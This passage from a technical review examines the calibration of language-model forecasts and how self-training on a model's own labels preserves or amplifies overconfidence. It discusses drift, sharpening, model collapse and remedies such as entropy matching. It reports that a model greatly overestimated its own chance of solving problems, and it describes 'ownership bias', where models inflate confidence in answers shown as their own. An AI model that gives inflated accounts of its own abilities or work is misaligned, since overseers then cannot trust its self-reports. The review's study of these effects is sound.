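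The small number of matches limits the finding more. If 40 teams each had a 50% chance of winning, the share that won would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. The study can therefore rule out errors as large as those at the top of Claude Opus 4.5's reliability diagram, but not errors of around 5 points.

The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. Schröder and colleagues ranked these ratings within each model and found that the favoured outcome occurred in 49.8% of the forecasts with the lowest ratings and 73.1% of those with the highest. The ratings therefore helped identify the better forecasts, though they were not calibrated probabilities.

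### Why the findings differ

The models in Bosse and colleagues' study, which used generated questions, seemed underconfident. Their average forecasts were well above the base rate of 29%, and so too close to 50%.

A model that overestimates the chance of yes can appear to be hedging when the base rate is low and overconfident when it is high. For example, if its odds are always 1.7 times too high, it will give 30% to an event with a true probability of 20%, which looks like hedging, and 87% to an event with a true probability of 80%, which looks like overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.5 also overestimated the chance of yes on Nel's questions, where its average forecast was 44% and the base rate was 40%. But this tendency can't fully explain its errors, because 19% of the events to which it gave less than 10% happened, and overestimating the chance of yes would not make forecasts too low.

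*Combining forecasts* can also change the direction of the error. In Satopää and colleagues' coin game, suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that two tosses both land heads, but one sees only the first toss and the other only the second. Each says 0.5 after seeing heads and 0 after seeing tails, and both are calibrated. When both tosses are heads, their average is 0.5, although two heads is certain. When only one is heads, their average is 0.25, although two heads is impossible. The average is underconfident because neither forecaster knows what the other saw. But if the individual forecasters are overconfident, averaging can bring them closer to calibration. It is therefore unsurprising that the bot makers Wilson surveyed disagreed about whether to adjust their forecasts after combining them.

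How much combining forecasts helps depends on which forecasters are in the group. Averaging the seven football models' forecasts improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, because the models mostly agreed. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

Hard questions lead to overconfidence only if a model does not lower its confidence on them. Two very small samples from Nel's results illustrate this. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on only 4 of 11 cryptocurrency questions, but its Brier score was 0.240, so most of its probabilities must have been close to 50%. On 19 questions about whether someone would say particular words in public, it was right 10 times but scored 0.357, so it must have been confident in several of its wrong answers. A larger test suggests that unfamiliar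 questions make forecasts worse. The smaller Eternis model's ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, and its AUROC fell to 0.587, close to chance.

Search improves scores, but its effect on calibration is less clear. In the football study, it lowered the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512 (95% interval for the improvement, 0.004 to 0.040). The calibration curves roughly followed the diagonal with and without search, so a lack of current information does not by itself make models overconfident. When search was available, the share of forecasts with a recorded search ranged from 48% to 100% across the seven models.

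The search results may matter more. The smaller Eternis model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when its news articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% when they did not. A model with the same confidence in both cases would be underconfident after a successful search and overconfident after a failed one. To be calibrated, it has to detect when its search has missed something important.

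The time until an event had little effect on the football forecasts. With search, the Brier score improved by 0.0054 between the opening of a tournament stage and the day before a match, and by another 0.0021 by two hours before kick-off. These periods are short, and Nel's questions all resolved within 46 days of one another, so both sets of forecasts provide little evidence about calibration on events several years away.

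Schröder and colleagues varied whether the prompt asked for the scoreline or the probabilities first, and found almost no effect on the scores of football forecasts. The difference was 0.0008, with an interval that included zero. But Nel's results suggest that a confusing prompt can ruin a measurement, and that telling a model to be calibrated is not enough to make it calibrated.

Of these causes, the base rate and the combining of forecasts can best explain why studies find errors in opposite directions, because each can reverse the direction of the error. Nobody has tested this by giving the same current models several question sets and varying one factor at a time. Until someone does, a correction that works on one question set may worsen forecasts on another.

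### Forecasts of a model's own success

Models are most clearly overconfident when they forecast what they will achieve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Princeton researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes. They told it to choose only problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to give a probability for each. The researchers dropped 13 after an audit, and the model then tried to solve the other 87.

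The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine of the 87 problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Its ECE of 0.513 is almost the same as the difference between its average forecast and its success rate, so its forecasts were too high throughout their range. A sample of 87 is too small to detect a small error, but it is large enough to detect this one, because the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 5% to 19%, far below the lowest forecast the model was allowed to give.

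The model chose the problems itself, which makes its errors more visible. Choosing this way wouldn't lower a calibrated forecaster's success rate, because it would still solve about 60% of the problems it put at 60%. But a forecaster that sometimes mistakes hard problems for easy ones will tend to choose the ones it misjudged. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 open problems and a 5% chance of solving each of 900 others. If it gives 60% to all of the easier problems and one in ten of the hard ones, it will choose 190 problems and solve only about 34% of them. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did much worse than this, so it must have misjudged more than an occasional hard problem. The study can't show how well calibrated the model would be on problems it considered out of reach.

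Forecasts like these are hard partly because a new model has no record of its own attempts to learn from, and most of what it has read about AI describes weaker systems. Mathematicians have also usually solved the problems that yield to familiar methods, so the ones still open are a misleading sample. An argument that looks promising can also fail at a single step. By contrast, a model forecasting a central bank's decision can start from how often the bank has changed its rate in the past.

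The model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved than to the others, though nine successes are too few to measure this well. Its forecasts might help a mathematician decide which problem to give it first, but they would badly mislead anyone planning around how many problems it will solve.

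## What happens when a model learns from its own judgements

Researchers could easily check ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts about its own proofs by having the model attempt the problems. Most forecasts take much longer to check, which is one reason developers use *self-training*, or training a model on answers, probabilities or grades that it produced itself. An *outcome label*, by contrast, is a training label taken from what happened in the world. Self-training can preserve, damage or sometimes improve a model's calibration, depending mostly on how developers turn the model's output into labels.

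### What the model supplies and what comes from outside

| The model supplies | Example | What enters from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The model writes questions from news articles, and later events decide the answers | The articles and the outcomes |
| Reasoning | The model reasons its way to several forecasts, and training favours those that score best against the outcome | The outcome |
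| Probabilities | The model's forecast of 0.8 becomes the training target for the same question | Nothing |
| Yes/no labels | The model answers a question 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the label | Nothing |
| Grades | The model rates its own answers from 1 to 10 and trains on the best | Nothing, unless a person or a separate program does the checking |

Training on generated questions can form a closed loop or an open one, depending on where the answers come from. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes training on tens of thousands of questions generated from news, with rewards for accuracy and for the Brier score. Real events supply the answers. In R-Zero, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) review in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, one model earns rewards for writing problems on which another is about 50% confident.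 The second model then trains on its own majority answers, so nothing in either model's training checks whether those answers are right.

A model can also be trained on new evidence before the outcome is known. If it forecasts an election in May and again in September after reading the news, the September forecast is a better-informed training target for the May one. But the September forecast may still reflect the model's tendencies, such as giving 0.95 to anything it judges likely.

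### The argument that self-training reinforces errors

The case against self-training rests on three premises:

1. The labels a model produces contain its errors.
2. Training fits the model to its labels.
3. No outcome contradicts the labels.

There is good evidence that a model's labels will contain systematic errors. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on scenarios in which they had to infer a probability. All of them were biased, 14 towards optimism and two towards pessimism. The bias disappeared when the scenario stated the base rate, so it affects the questions for which a developer would most want labels, those where nobody has written down the right probability.

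The proof about proper scores implies that training fits a model's forecasts to its labels. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the label is yes. With outcome labels, q is the probability of the event, but with the model's own labels, it is the probability that the model labels the question yes. A proper scoring rule then rewards the model for predicting its own labels. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves a similar result for training on text. A learner that can represent the probabilities behind its training text will reproduce them, whatever their source.

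Nothing inside the training loop reveals the errors either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Bank of Korea test, point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong answer can look highly reliable if most of a model's samples agree on it.

These premises imply that errors persist, but critics of self-training usually claim that errors grow. This stronger claim has a long history in image recognition, where researchers had a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. In *pseudo-labelling*, a network labels the unlabelled pictures itself and then trains on them. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues describe how training on wrong predictions makes the network more confident in them and harder to correct, which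 they call *confirmation bias*.

With 4,000 true labels on a standard set of small pictures, their basic method misclassified 11.40% of validation pictures. Blending pairs of pictures and their labels, which discourages extreme confidence, reduced the error to 7.16%. With only 500 true labels, blending alone left an error of 32.10%, so the team also set a minimum number of true labels in each training batch.

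Their network used its own probabilities as labels, but the training also rewarded it for concentrating each prediction on a single class, so some of the growth in confidence was intended. The four calculations below look at the ways of making labels one at a time, to find out whether self-training itself makes errors grow. They are original illustrations, not published results, and they treat each question separately, although a real model uses the same parameters for all of them.

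### Training on the model's own probabilities

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to events that happen 60% of the time, and is then trained with 0.8 as the target. The loss is (p − 0.8)², where p is the model's forecast. Its slope is zero at p = 0.8, so the forecast stays at 0.8 after any number of training rounds. The expected Brier score stays at 0.28, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6.

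With outcome labels, the expected loss at 0.8 would have a slope of 2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4, so training would lower the forecast until it reached 0.6. When the label is the model's own probability, the slope is zero and the error stays the same.

Training a model on its own forecasts does change what it predicts if it made those forecasts under better conditions than it will have later. A developer might let the model search and reason at length, then train it to give the same probability immediately. The quick forecasts would then take on the errors of the slow ones, which may be smaller than the errors they replace.

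### Rounding forecasts to yes or no

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. A developer labels every question with a forecast above 0.5 as 1 and every other question as 0, then trains the model on these labels until it answers only 0 or 1.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Brier score | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
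| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Before training, the expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6. After training, events forecast at 1 happen 75% of the time and events forecast at 0 happen 25% of the time, so both forecasts differ from the observed frequency by 0.25. Accuracy hasn't changed, because every forecast is on the same side of 50% as before. But the expected Brier score has risen to 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%.

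A fitted correction can repair part of the damage. Replacing forecasts of 1 with 0.75 and forecasts of 0 with 0.25 lowers the Brier score to 0.1875. The rest of the loss is permanent, because questions that once had forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 now have the same forecast. Stopping training earlier avoids this permanent loss. If training moves each forecast only halfway to its label, 0.6 becomes 0.8 and the ECE is 0.125, but the forecasts keep their order, so a correction can recover the original probabilities.

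Here self-training has created errors in a forecaster that had none. The cause is the rounding, which discards the model's uncertainty before training begins.

### Sampling labels from the model's probability

A developer can avoid rounding by letting the model draw each label at random, with yes having probability p. Under the log score, a label y pushes the forecast by an amount proportional to the slope

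y/p − (1 − y)/(1 − p).

A yes gives a slope of 1/p, and a no gives −1/(1 − p). Weighting each by its probability gives the expected slope:

p × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The rare label pushes harder, which exactly offsets its rarity. The same holds for any set of possible answers, including long texts. If P(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's parameters, then

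Σ P(y) ∇log P(y) = Σ ∇P(y) = ∇ Σ P(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The middle steps use the identity ∇log P(y) = ∇P(y)/P(y), and the last uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Sumit and colleagues give this derivation to show that self-training does not have to make a model more confident.

The pushes cancel only on average, however. Suppose a model correctly gives 0.7 to an event, draws ten answers, and adopts the share of yes answers as its new forecast. It then repeats the process from there. The average forecast over many such questions stays at 0.7, but individual forecasts wander. If p_t is the forecast after t rounds and each round uses M samples, the expected Brier score is

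0.21 + variance of p_t = 0.21 + 0.21 × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^t).

| Rounds | Expected Brier score, 10 samples per round | Expected Brier score, 100 samples per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.216 |
| 7 | 0.320 | 0.224 |
| 20 | 0.394 | 0.248 |

In Satopää and colleagues' terms, bias stays at zero while noise grows. The forecasts also become overconfident as a group, because they spread towards 0 and 1 while every event still has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast that reaches 0 or 1 stays there, because all later samples will agree. Eventually about 70% of the forecasts are at 1 and 30% at 0, with an expected Brier score of 0.42.

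Riis shows that words in recycled text follow the same mathematics, known in biology as Wright–Fisher drift. The expected share of a rare word stays constant, but each round adds variance of μ(1 − μ)/M, where μ is the word's share and M is the number of words drawn. If a rare word is by chance not drawn in one round, it is lost for good, just as a small population can lose a rare gene that isn't harmful.

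Real training often breaks the conditions under which the pushes cancel. Many systems drop the least likely tokens when sampling. If a system keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.96 will never sample "no". Training on the same sampled answer twice also pulls the model further towards that answer instead of towards its full range of answers. Sumit and colleagues traced the rise in confidence during their own training loop to these two practices.

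Reusing random numbers can have a similar effect. *Break Step* (2026) analyses a simplified loop that replays the same random draws every round. The replayed draws favour the same answers each time, so they push the model in a consistent direction, whereas fresh draws only spread the probabilities out.

### Keeping the answers the model prefers

Selecting which answers to train on shifts the forecast even when the sampling is exact. Suppose a model gives yes a probability of 0.7, and a developer keeps all of its yes answers but only half of its no answers, because the model is less confident in them. The share of yes among the kept answers is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or 0.82. If the model learns to forecast that share and the process repeats, the odds of yes double every round. The forecast reaches 0.90 after two rounds and 0.997 after seven.

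He and colleagues derive the same kind of update for majority voting, where the model earns a reward for giving its most common answer. If training ran to its optimum in each round, the new probability of that answer would be

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β controls how strongly training penalises a departure from the previous version of the model. This multiplies the odds by e^(1/β), so doubling them is the case e^(1/β) = 2. Actual training takes a single step per round and moves only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the model still converges to certainty if the majority answer stays the same and every round raises its probability. This shift of probability towards answers that a model already favours is called *sharpening*.

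Sharpening makes errors grow when the model's forecast starts on the wrong side of 50%. If an event has a 30% chance and the model forecasts 60%, doubling the odds seven times raises the forecast to 99.5% and the expected Brier score from 0.30 to 0.69. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a small model was trained separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with its own confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether that preference was right or wrong.

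Taking more samples makes a majority-vote label more stable, but it doesn't correct the label when the model is usually wrong. Wang and colleagues split the errors of majority voting into those caused by too few samples and those that would remain with unlimited samples. For a yes-or-no problem, the part due to limited sampling is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where m is the number of samples and ρ is the chance that one sample is right, so it shrinks quickly as m grows. But if a model is right only 40% of the time, one sample gives a wrong label 60% of the time, while the majority of 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time.

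Training on majority votes poses a further problem for forecasting. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, so moving all the probability to the majority answer is right if the majority is correct. But the best available forecast of an event may be 0.7, and a majority vote gives only yes or no. A perfect forecaster that trained on its own majority votes would go from 0.7 to 1, which would worsen its expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

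Some filters that make sense in mathematics harm the calibration of forecasts, even when they use real outcomes, because they remove the questions the model got wrong. One variant in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) checks the majority answers against the correct ones and discards the questions the majority got wrong. Applied to 100 events that a calibrated model puts at 0.7, this filter would drop the 30 that didn't happen and keep the 70 that did. All the remaining labels would be yes, so the model would learn to assign a probability of 1.

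### Model collapse and the value of old data

Drift and selection both contribute to *model collapse*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. As generations of models train on their predecessors' output, what they produce gradually diverges from the original data. Rare events disappear first, and later the output loses most of its variety. The main cause is that each generation trains on a finite sample, but limits on what a model can represent and flaws in the training procedure also add errors.

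In their simplest case, with a fixed set of possible events and no fitting error, one event always ends up with all the probability. The chance that it is a particular event equals that event's original probability, just as forecasts that start at 0.7 end at 1 about 70% of the time. In their experiment, a small language model generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuations instead of sampling in proportion to probability. This combines drift with selection, and we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. Performance fell over the generations, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round.

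In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers do not usually discard old data. They trained successive generations of small language models on children's stories. Errors on held-out stories increased when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the original stories and all earlier output. Earlier research had proved that replacing the data makes a simple linear model's error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that argument to prove that accumulating data keeps the error below a fixed limit.

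The forecasting example behaves the same way. Suppose the forecast of 0.7 began as the share of yes among ten real outcomes of similar events. Each round adds ten sampled labels to the pool and removes none, and the new forecast is the share of yes in the whole pool. After seven rounds, the expected Brier score is 0.221, compared with 0.320 when new labels replace the old ones. When labels accumulate, the expected score never exceeds 0.224, because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

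Some disagreement about collapse comes from different definitions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for errors that keep growing, so a model can get worse without collapsing by their definition. In their experiment with generated faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

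Keeping old data while adding new data protects against random sampling error but not against other sources of error. If the original forecast was 0.8 and the true probability is 0.6, adding labels sampled from that forecast will keep the average at 0.8. If each new batch contains only preferred answers, the old data slow the move towards certainty but don't stop it, because generated data make up a growing share of the pool. Old outcomes also provide no information about new kinds of event.

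### When a model can check its own work

In some experiments, however, self-training does improve a model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that it cannot create information, but argue that a model may hold knowledge it can't easily use and that training can make this knowledge easier to reach. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but it is easy to check that 89 × 97 gives the right number. A model that generates many answers, checks them and trains on those that pass could learn to give good answers directly.

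Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure a model's potential to improve from its own judgements with the *generation–verification gap*. This gap is the average quality of the model's answers after it has filtered or reweighted them by its own grades, minus their average quality before. For a model that is right on 50% of its answers and on 60% of those it approves, the gap is 10 percentage points. Training can improve the model if its answers vary in quality, its grades tend to be higher for better answers, and training reproduces the filtered answers faithfully.

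Models in 2024 often did not meet these conditions. The smallest had no positive gap on mathematics problems under nearly all the checking methods. In larger models, the gap fell to about zero after a few rounds, and their answers became less varied. Most models did not improve on tasks that required recalling facts, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either.

Forecasts of one-off events mostly resemble the factual questions. A model that gave 0.83 to the Bank of Korea holding its rate could not learn the bank's decision by rereading its own reasoning. If the model grades its forecast, the grade is another forecast based on the same evidence. Some parts of the work are easier to check than to produce, though. A model can verify the date of the next meeting, the arithmetic, or whether an article supports the claim it is cited for. Fixing errors in these could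 improve the forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

Related forecasts can also be checked against each other. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 70% chance of winning by at least five. At least one of these forecasts is wrong, because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The smallest adjustment that makes them consistent sets both to 65%. If the true probabilities are 60% and 40%, this reduces the total squared error from 0.090 to 0.065. Adjusting forecasts this way never increases their total squared distance from the true probabilities, but it can worsen a forecast that somebody needs. In this example, it moves the forecast for the smaller win from the correct 60% to 65%.

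Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested several ways of reconciling related forecasts by GPT-5.1 with search:

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them, without extra training | +4.0% |
| Model trained to reconcile them, using real outcomes | −9.3% |
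| The same kind of model without access to the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% |

Both methods in the top two rows removed every inconsistency the researchers measured, but one of them made the forecasts worse. Consistency is therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy. A model that gives 0.8 to an event and 0.2 to its opposite is consistent even if the right numbers are 0.6 and 0.4. The largest improvement came from a method that learned from outcomes, so it does not show how much consistency checks alone could improve forecasts.

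### When averaging removes noise

A model's forecasts of the same question vary from run to run, and some of this variation is random. As *AIA Forecaster* explains, averaging the forecasts gives a better Brier score than picking one of them at random. For any set of runs,

average score of the single runs = score of their average + variance between the runs.

Murphy's searching agent gave forecasts on one question with a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs. With that much variation, averaging many runs improves the Brier score on the question by about 0.04. In Yuan and colleagues' test, averaging ten runs lowered the overall Brier score by 6.6%. A developer could train a model to give this average in a single run. This self-training would use no outside information, yet it would improve the model's forecasts and avoid the compute needed for repeated runs.

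Training a model on the average of its own forecasts removes only the random variation between runs. Once the model gives the average every time, there is no variation left to remove. Errors that all the runs share remain, such as the optimism that *OptimismBench* found. People have a milder form of the same problem. Research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging estimates from different people, although asking the person to start from a different premise increases the benefit.

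Adding other language models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. At that correlation, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models could never raise this above 1.3. Labels from a group of models therefore don't depend on one model's judgement alone, but they contain many of the mistakes that a single model would make.

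Averaging a model's repeated answers preserves uncertainty that majority voting discards. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and says yes seven times. The average gives a label of 0.7, which has less random error than a single answer. The majority vote gives a label of 1, which pushes the model towards certainty. Developers have a reason to prefer the vote for mathematics problems, because each problem has one right answer. The average is the safer label for forecasts, but developers still need outcomes to check whether 0.7 was right.

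## Experiments on self-training and overconfidence

Most experiments on self-training and overconfidence use quiz, exam or mathematics questions with known answers, because researchers can score those immediately. They usually measure the probability a model puts on its chosen answer, not a probability it writes down for a future event. The results still bear on forecasting, since training that pushes a model towards the answers it already favours will also do so on questions about future events. The harm may even be greater for forecasts, because near-certainty is rarely justified before an event.

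The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test but underconfident on science trivia.

One of the sets, LifeEval, resembles forecasting. The model is given a person's sex and age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability for each guess, and the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time. The five reasoning models were almost calibrated on average, with an average confidence of 53.5% and a true probability of 54.2%. The other six had an average confidence of 66.5%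 and a true probability of 52.8%. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. A model's overconfidence on one quiz is therefore a poor predictor of its overconfidence about uncertain events.

### Models that revise their own answers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a different team from the one behind *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, measured calibration while models repeatedly tried to improve their answers to exam questions in 57 subjects. They compared three methods:

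- **Basic prompting.** The model answers, writes feedback on its answer and revises it, then repeats the last two steps.
- **Reasoning first.** The model writes up to 128 or 512 tokens of reasoning before it answers, then goes through the same loop.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model first trains on an existing set of self-corrections.

Only fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so most of the study tests models that reread their own output rather than train on it. The two models, Llama 2 7B and a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, are long out of date.

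Expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose over the rounds. For the answers they were most confident in, both models were more overconfident in the fifth round than in the first. Fine-tuning improved Llama 2's accuracy and ECE compared with basic prompting, but made the DeepSeek-based model's calibration worse.

The absolute ECE values are hard to interpret. Llama 2's were highest with basic prompting, where they stayed below about 0.7, and the DeepSeek-based model's were higher still. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, an ECE of 0.7 means it is right at most 30% of the time, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Some of the error may therefore come from how the study extracted answers or confidence, so the upward trend is better evidence than the absolute values.

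Huang and colleagues also fitted a temperature correction at different points in the process. A single correction after all the rounds gave the lowest ECE. Correcting only before the first round, or after every round, left ECE relatively high, and for Llama 2 higher than with no correction. This is probably because each revision shifts the model's confidence, so a correction fitted earlier no longer applies. In the abstract, they name correction after every round as the best method, but their results and conclusion support a single correction at the end.

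### Five rounds of training on a model's own answers

Sumit and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on its own short answers to 3,000 trivia questions, without checking whether any were right. They then had the new model answer the same questions, and repeated the process for five rounds. They tested each version on 600 separate multiple-choice exam questions, measuring its confidence by the probabilities it gave to the option letters. Each main result is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

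The original model was so overconfident that it needed a temperature of about 10.5 to become calibrated. On a yes-or-no question, that temperature would turn a probability of 0.999999 into 0.79. The model gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions.

| Measure | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
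| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of questions | 0.867 | 0.800 |

The changes in accuracy and AUROC are small enough to be due to chance. Confidence changed more clearly, ending 4.9 percentage points above accuracy with the original model's correction applied (standard deviation 0.6 points across the three runs). Raw ECE rose by only 0.015, but it is barely sensitive to such a change in a model this overconfident.

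The model's most confident answers also became less reliable, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. Of its 120 most confident answers, 104 were right at the start and an average of 96 at the end. Average precision, a measure of ranking that gives extra weight to the most confident answers, fell significantly in all three runs.

### Where the extra confidence came from

Training on exact samples leaves a model's confidence unchanged on average. Sumit and colleagues traced the extra confidence to two practices in their loop that broke this condition, truncated sampling and training on each answer twice. Truncation had more effect as the model became more confident. Under truncation, the model always chose a token if its probability was at least 95%. There was such a token at 73% of steps in the original model and at 90% after five rounds.

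To separate the two causes, they tracked the *entropy* of the model's answers, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across tokens and is zero when one token has all of it. In the standard loop, average entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. The table shows the share of entropy that remained in each round under different versions of the loop.

| Sampling | Training | Entropy kept per round |
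|---|---|---|
| Truncated | All answers, twice | 79.5% |
| Exact | All answers, twice | 85.6% |
| Truncated | Half of the answers, twice | 88.1% |
| Truncated | All answers, once | 94.4% |
| Exact | All answers, once | 100.3% |

Training once on all of the answers kept more entropy than training twice on half of them, although both take the same number of steps. The improvement from using each answer once therefore did not come only from halving the amount of training. Repetition itself lowered entropy, and it accounted for most of the fall. With exact sampling and a single pass, entropy stayed flat, as the theory predicts, though this result comes from one run.

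Although entropy stayed flat in that run, the model's confidence on the exam questions ended 7.3 points below its accuracy. A self-training loop can leave the spread of a model's short answers unchanged and still shift its confidence on another type of question. A developer who trains a forecaster on its own written reasoning would therefore need to check its stated probabilities as well as the variety of its text.

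### What the remedies changed

Sumit and colleagues also tested several remedies for collapse and overconfidence:

- *Truncated cross-entropy* ignores tokens to which the model already gives more than 90% probability.
- An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly.
- *Focal loss* gives less weight to tokens the more confidently the model predicts them.
- Two exact samples per question show the model some of its own disagreement.
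- Reference answers from the original datasets replace half of the model's answers.

| Change to the standard loop | Drift | AUROC | ECE with the original temperature | ECE after entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Each answer used once | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
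| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Truncated cross-entropy, the entropy bonus and using each answer once all kept confidence close to accuracy, but none of them clearly improved the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Focal loss and two exact samples improved this ability but made the model underconfident. Training on reference answers, the standard defence against collapse, left confidence 19 points below accuracy. This is plausible even though reference answers are better than the model's own, because training on them moves probability to words that were unlikely under the model. None of the remedies noticeably reduced accuracy.

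The last column shows the effect of *entropy matching*, which recalibrates the model after each round of training without new labels. The researcher first fits a temperature to the original model, using questions with known answers, and records the average entropy of the corrected probabilities. After each round, they choose the temperature that gives the retrained model the same average entropy on those questions.

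With one exception, entropy matching came within 0.010 of the ECE that Sumit and colleagues got by refitting the temperature on labels. After focal loss, for example, it lowered ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, compared with 0.091 using labels. The exception was label smoothing, which trains the model towards less extreme targets and may change the shape of its probabilities in a way that a single temperature cannot undo. Matching also worked on a model with 8 billion parameters, where it reduced ECE from 0.247 to 0.057 after training only on reference answers. Focal loss followed by entropy matching gave good discrimination and reasonable calibration. Its AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop after the same correction.

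Entropy matching works here because the model's accuracy barely changed. Suppose a calibrated model gives 0.7 to its chosen answer on every yes-or-no question and is right 70% of the time. If its accuracy and confidence then both rise to 90%, matching its original entropy would push its confidence back to 70% and leave it underconfident by 20 points. The method therefore suits a training loop that adds no knowledge. A forecaster that trains on real outcomes should become more confident where it has learned something, and lower entropy alone doesn't show whether the added confidence is justified.

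The study also compared the remedies on only one small model and one set of 600 questions, with at most three runs per method. The effects are small, and the significance tests do not correct for the number of comparisons. Focal loss did not differ significantly from training on half of the answers, so part of its benefit may come from training less. Sumit and colleagues originally set out to test whether calibration gets worse before accuracy does, but only one of three runs supported that. They drew their distinction between overall confidence and discrimination after examining the results, so it needs a test on other models.

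### Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

In many self-training methods, a model grades its own answers, and the grades may be too high simply because the answers appear to be its own. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user or the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer either in the user's message or in the model's reply, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They call the difference between the two estimates *ownership bias*.

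The experiments tested six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions and measured confidence in three ways. The table shows how much more confident the models were in an answer when it was presented as their own.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Average increase (points) |
|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 |
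| Percentage written by the model | 18.1 |
| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 |

The abstract's figure of up to 26% corresponds to the average for the verbal scale. On that scale, the difference was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, the three differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without answer options.

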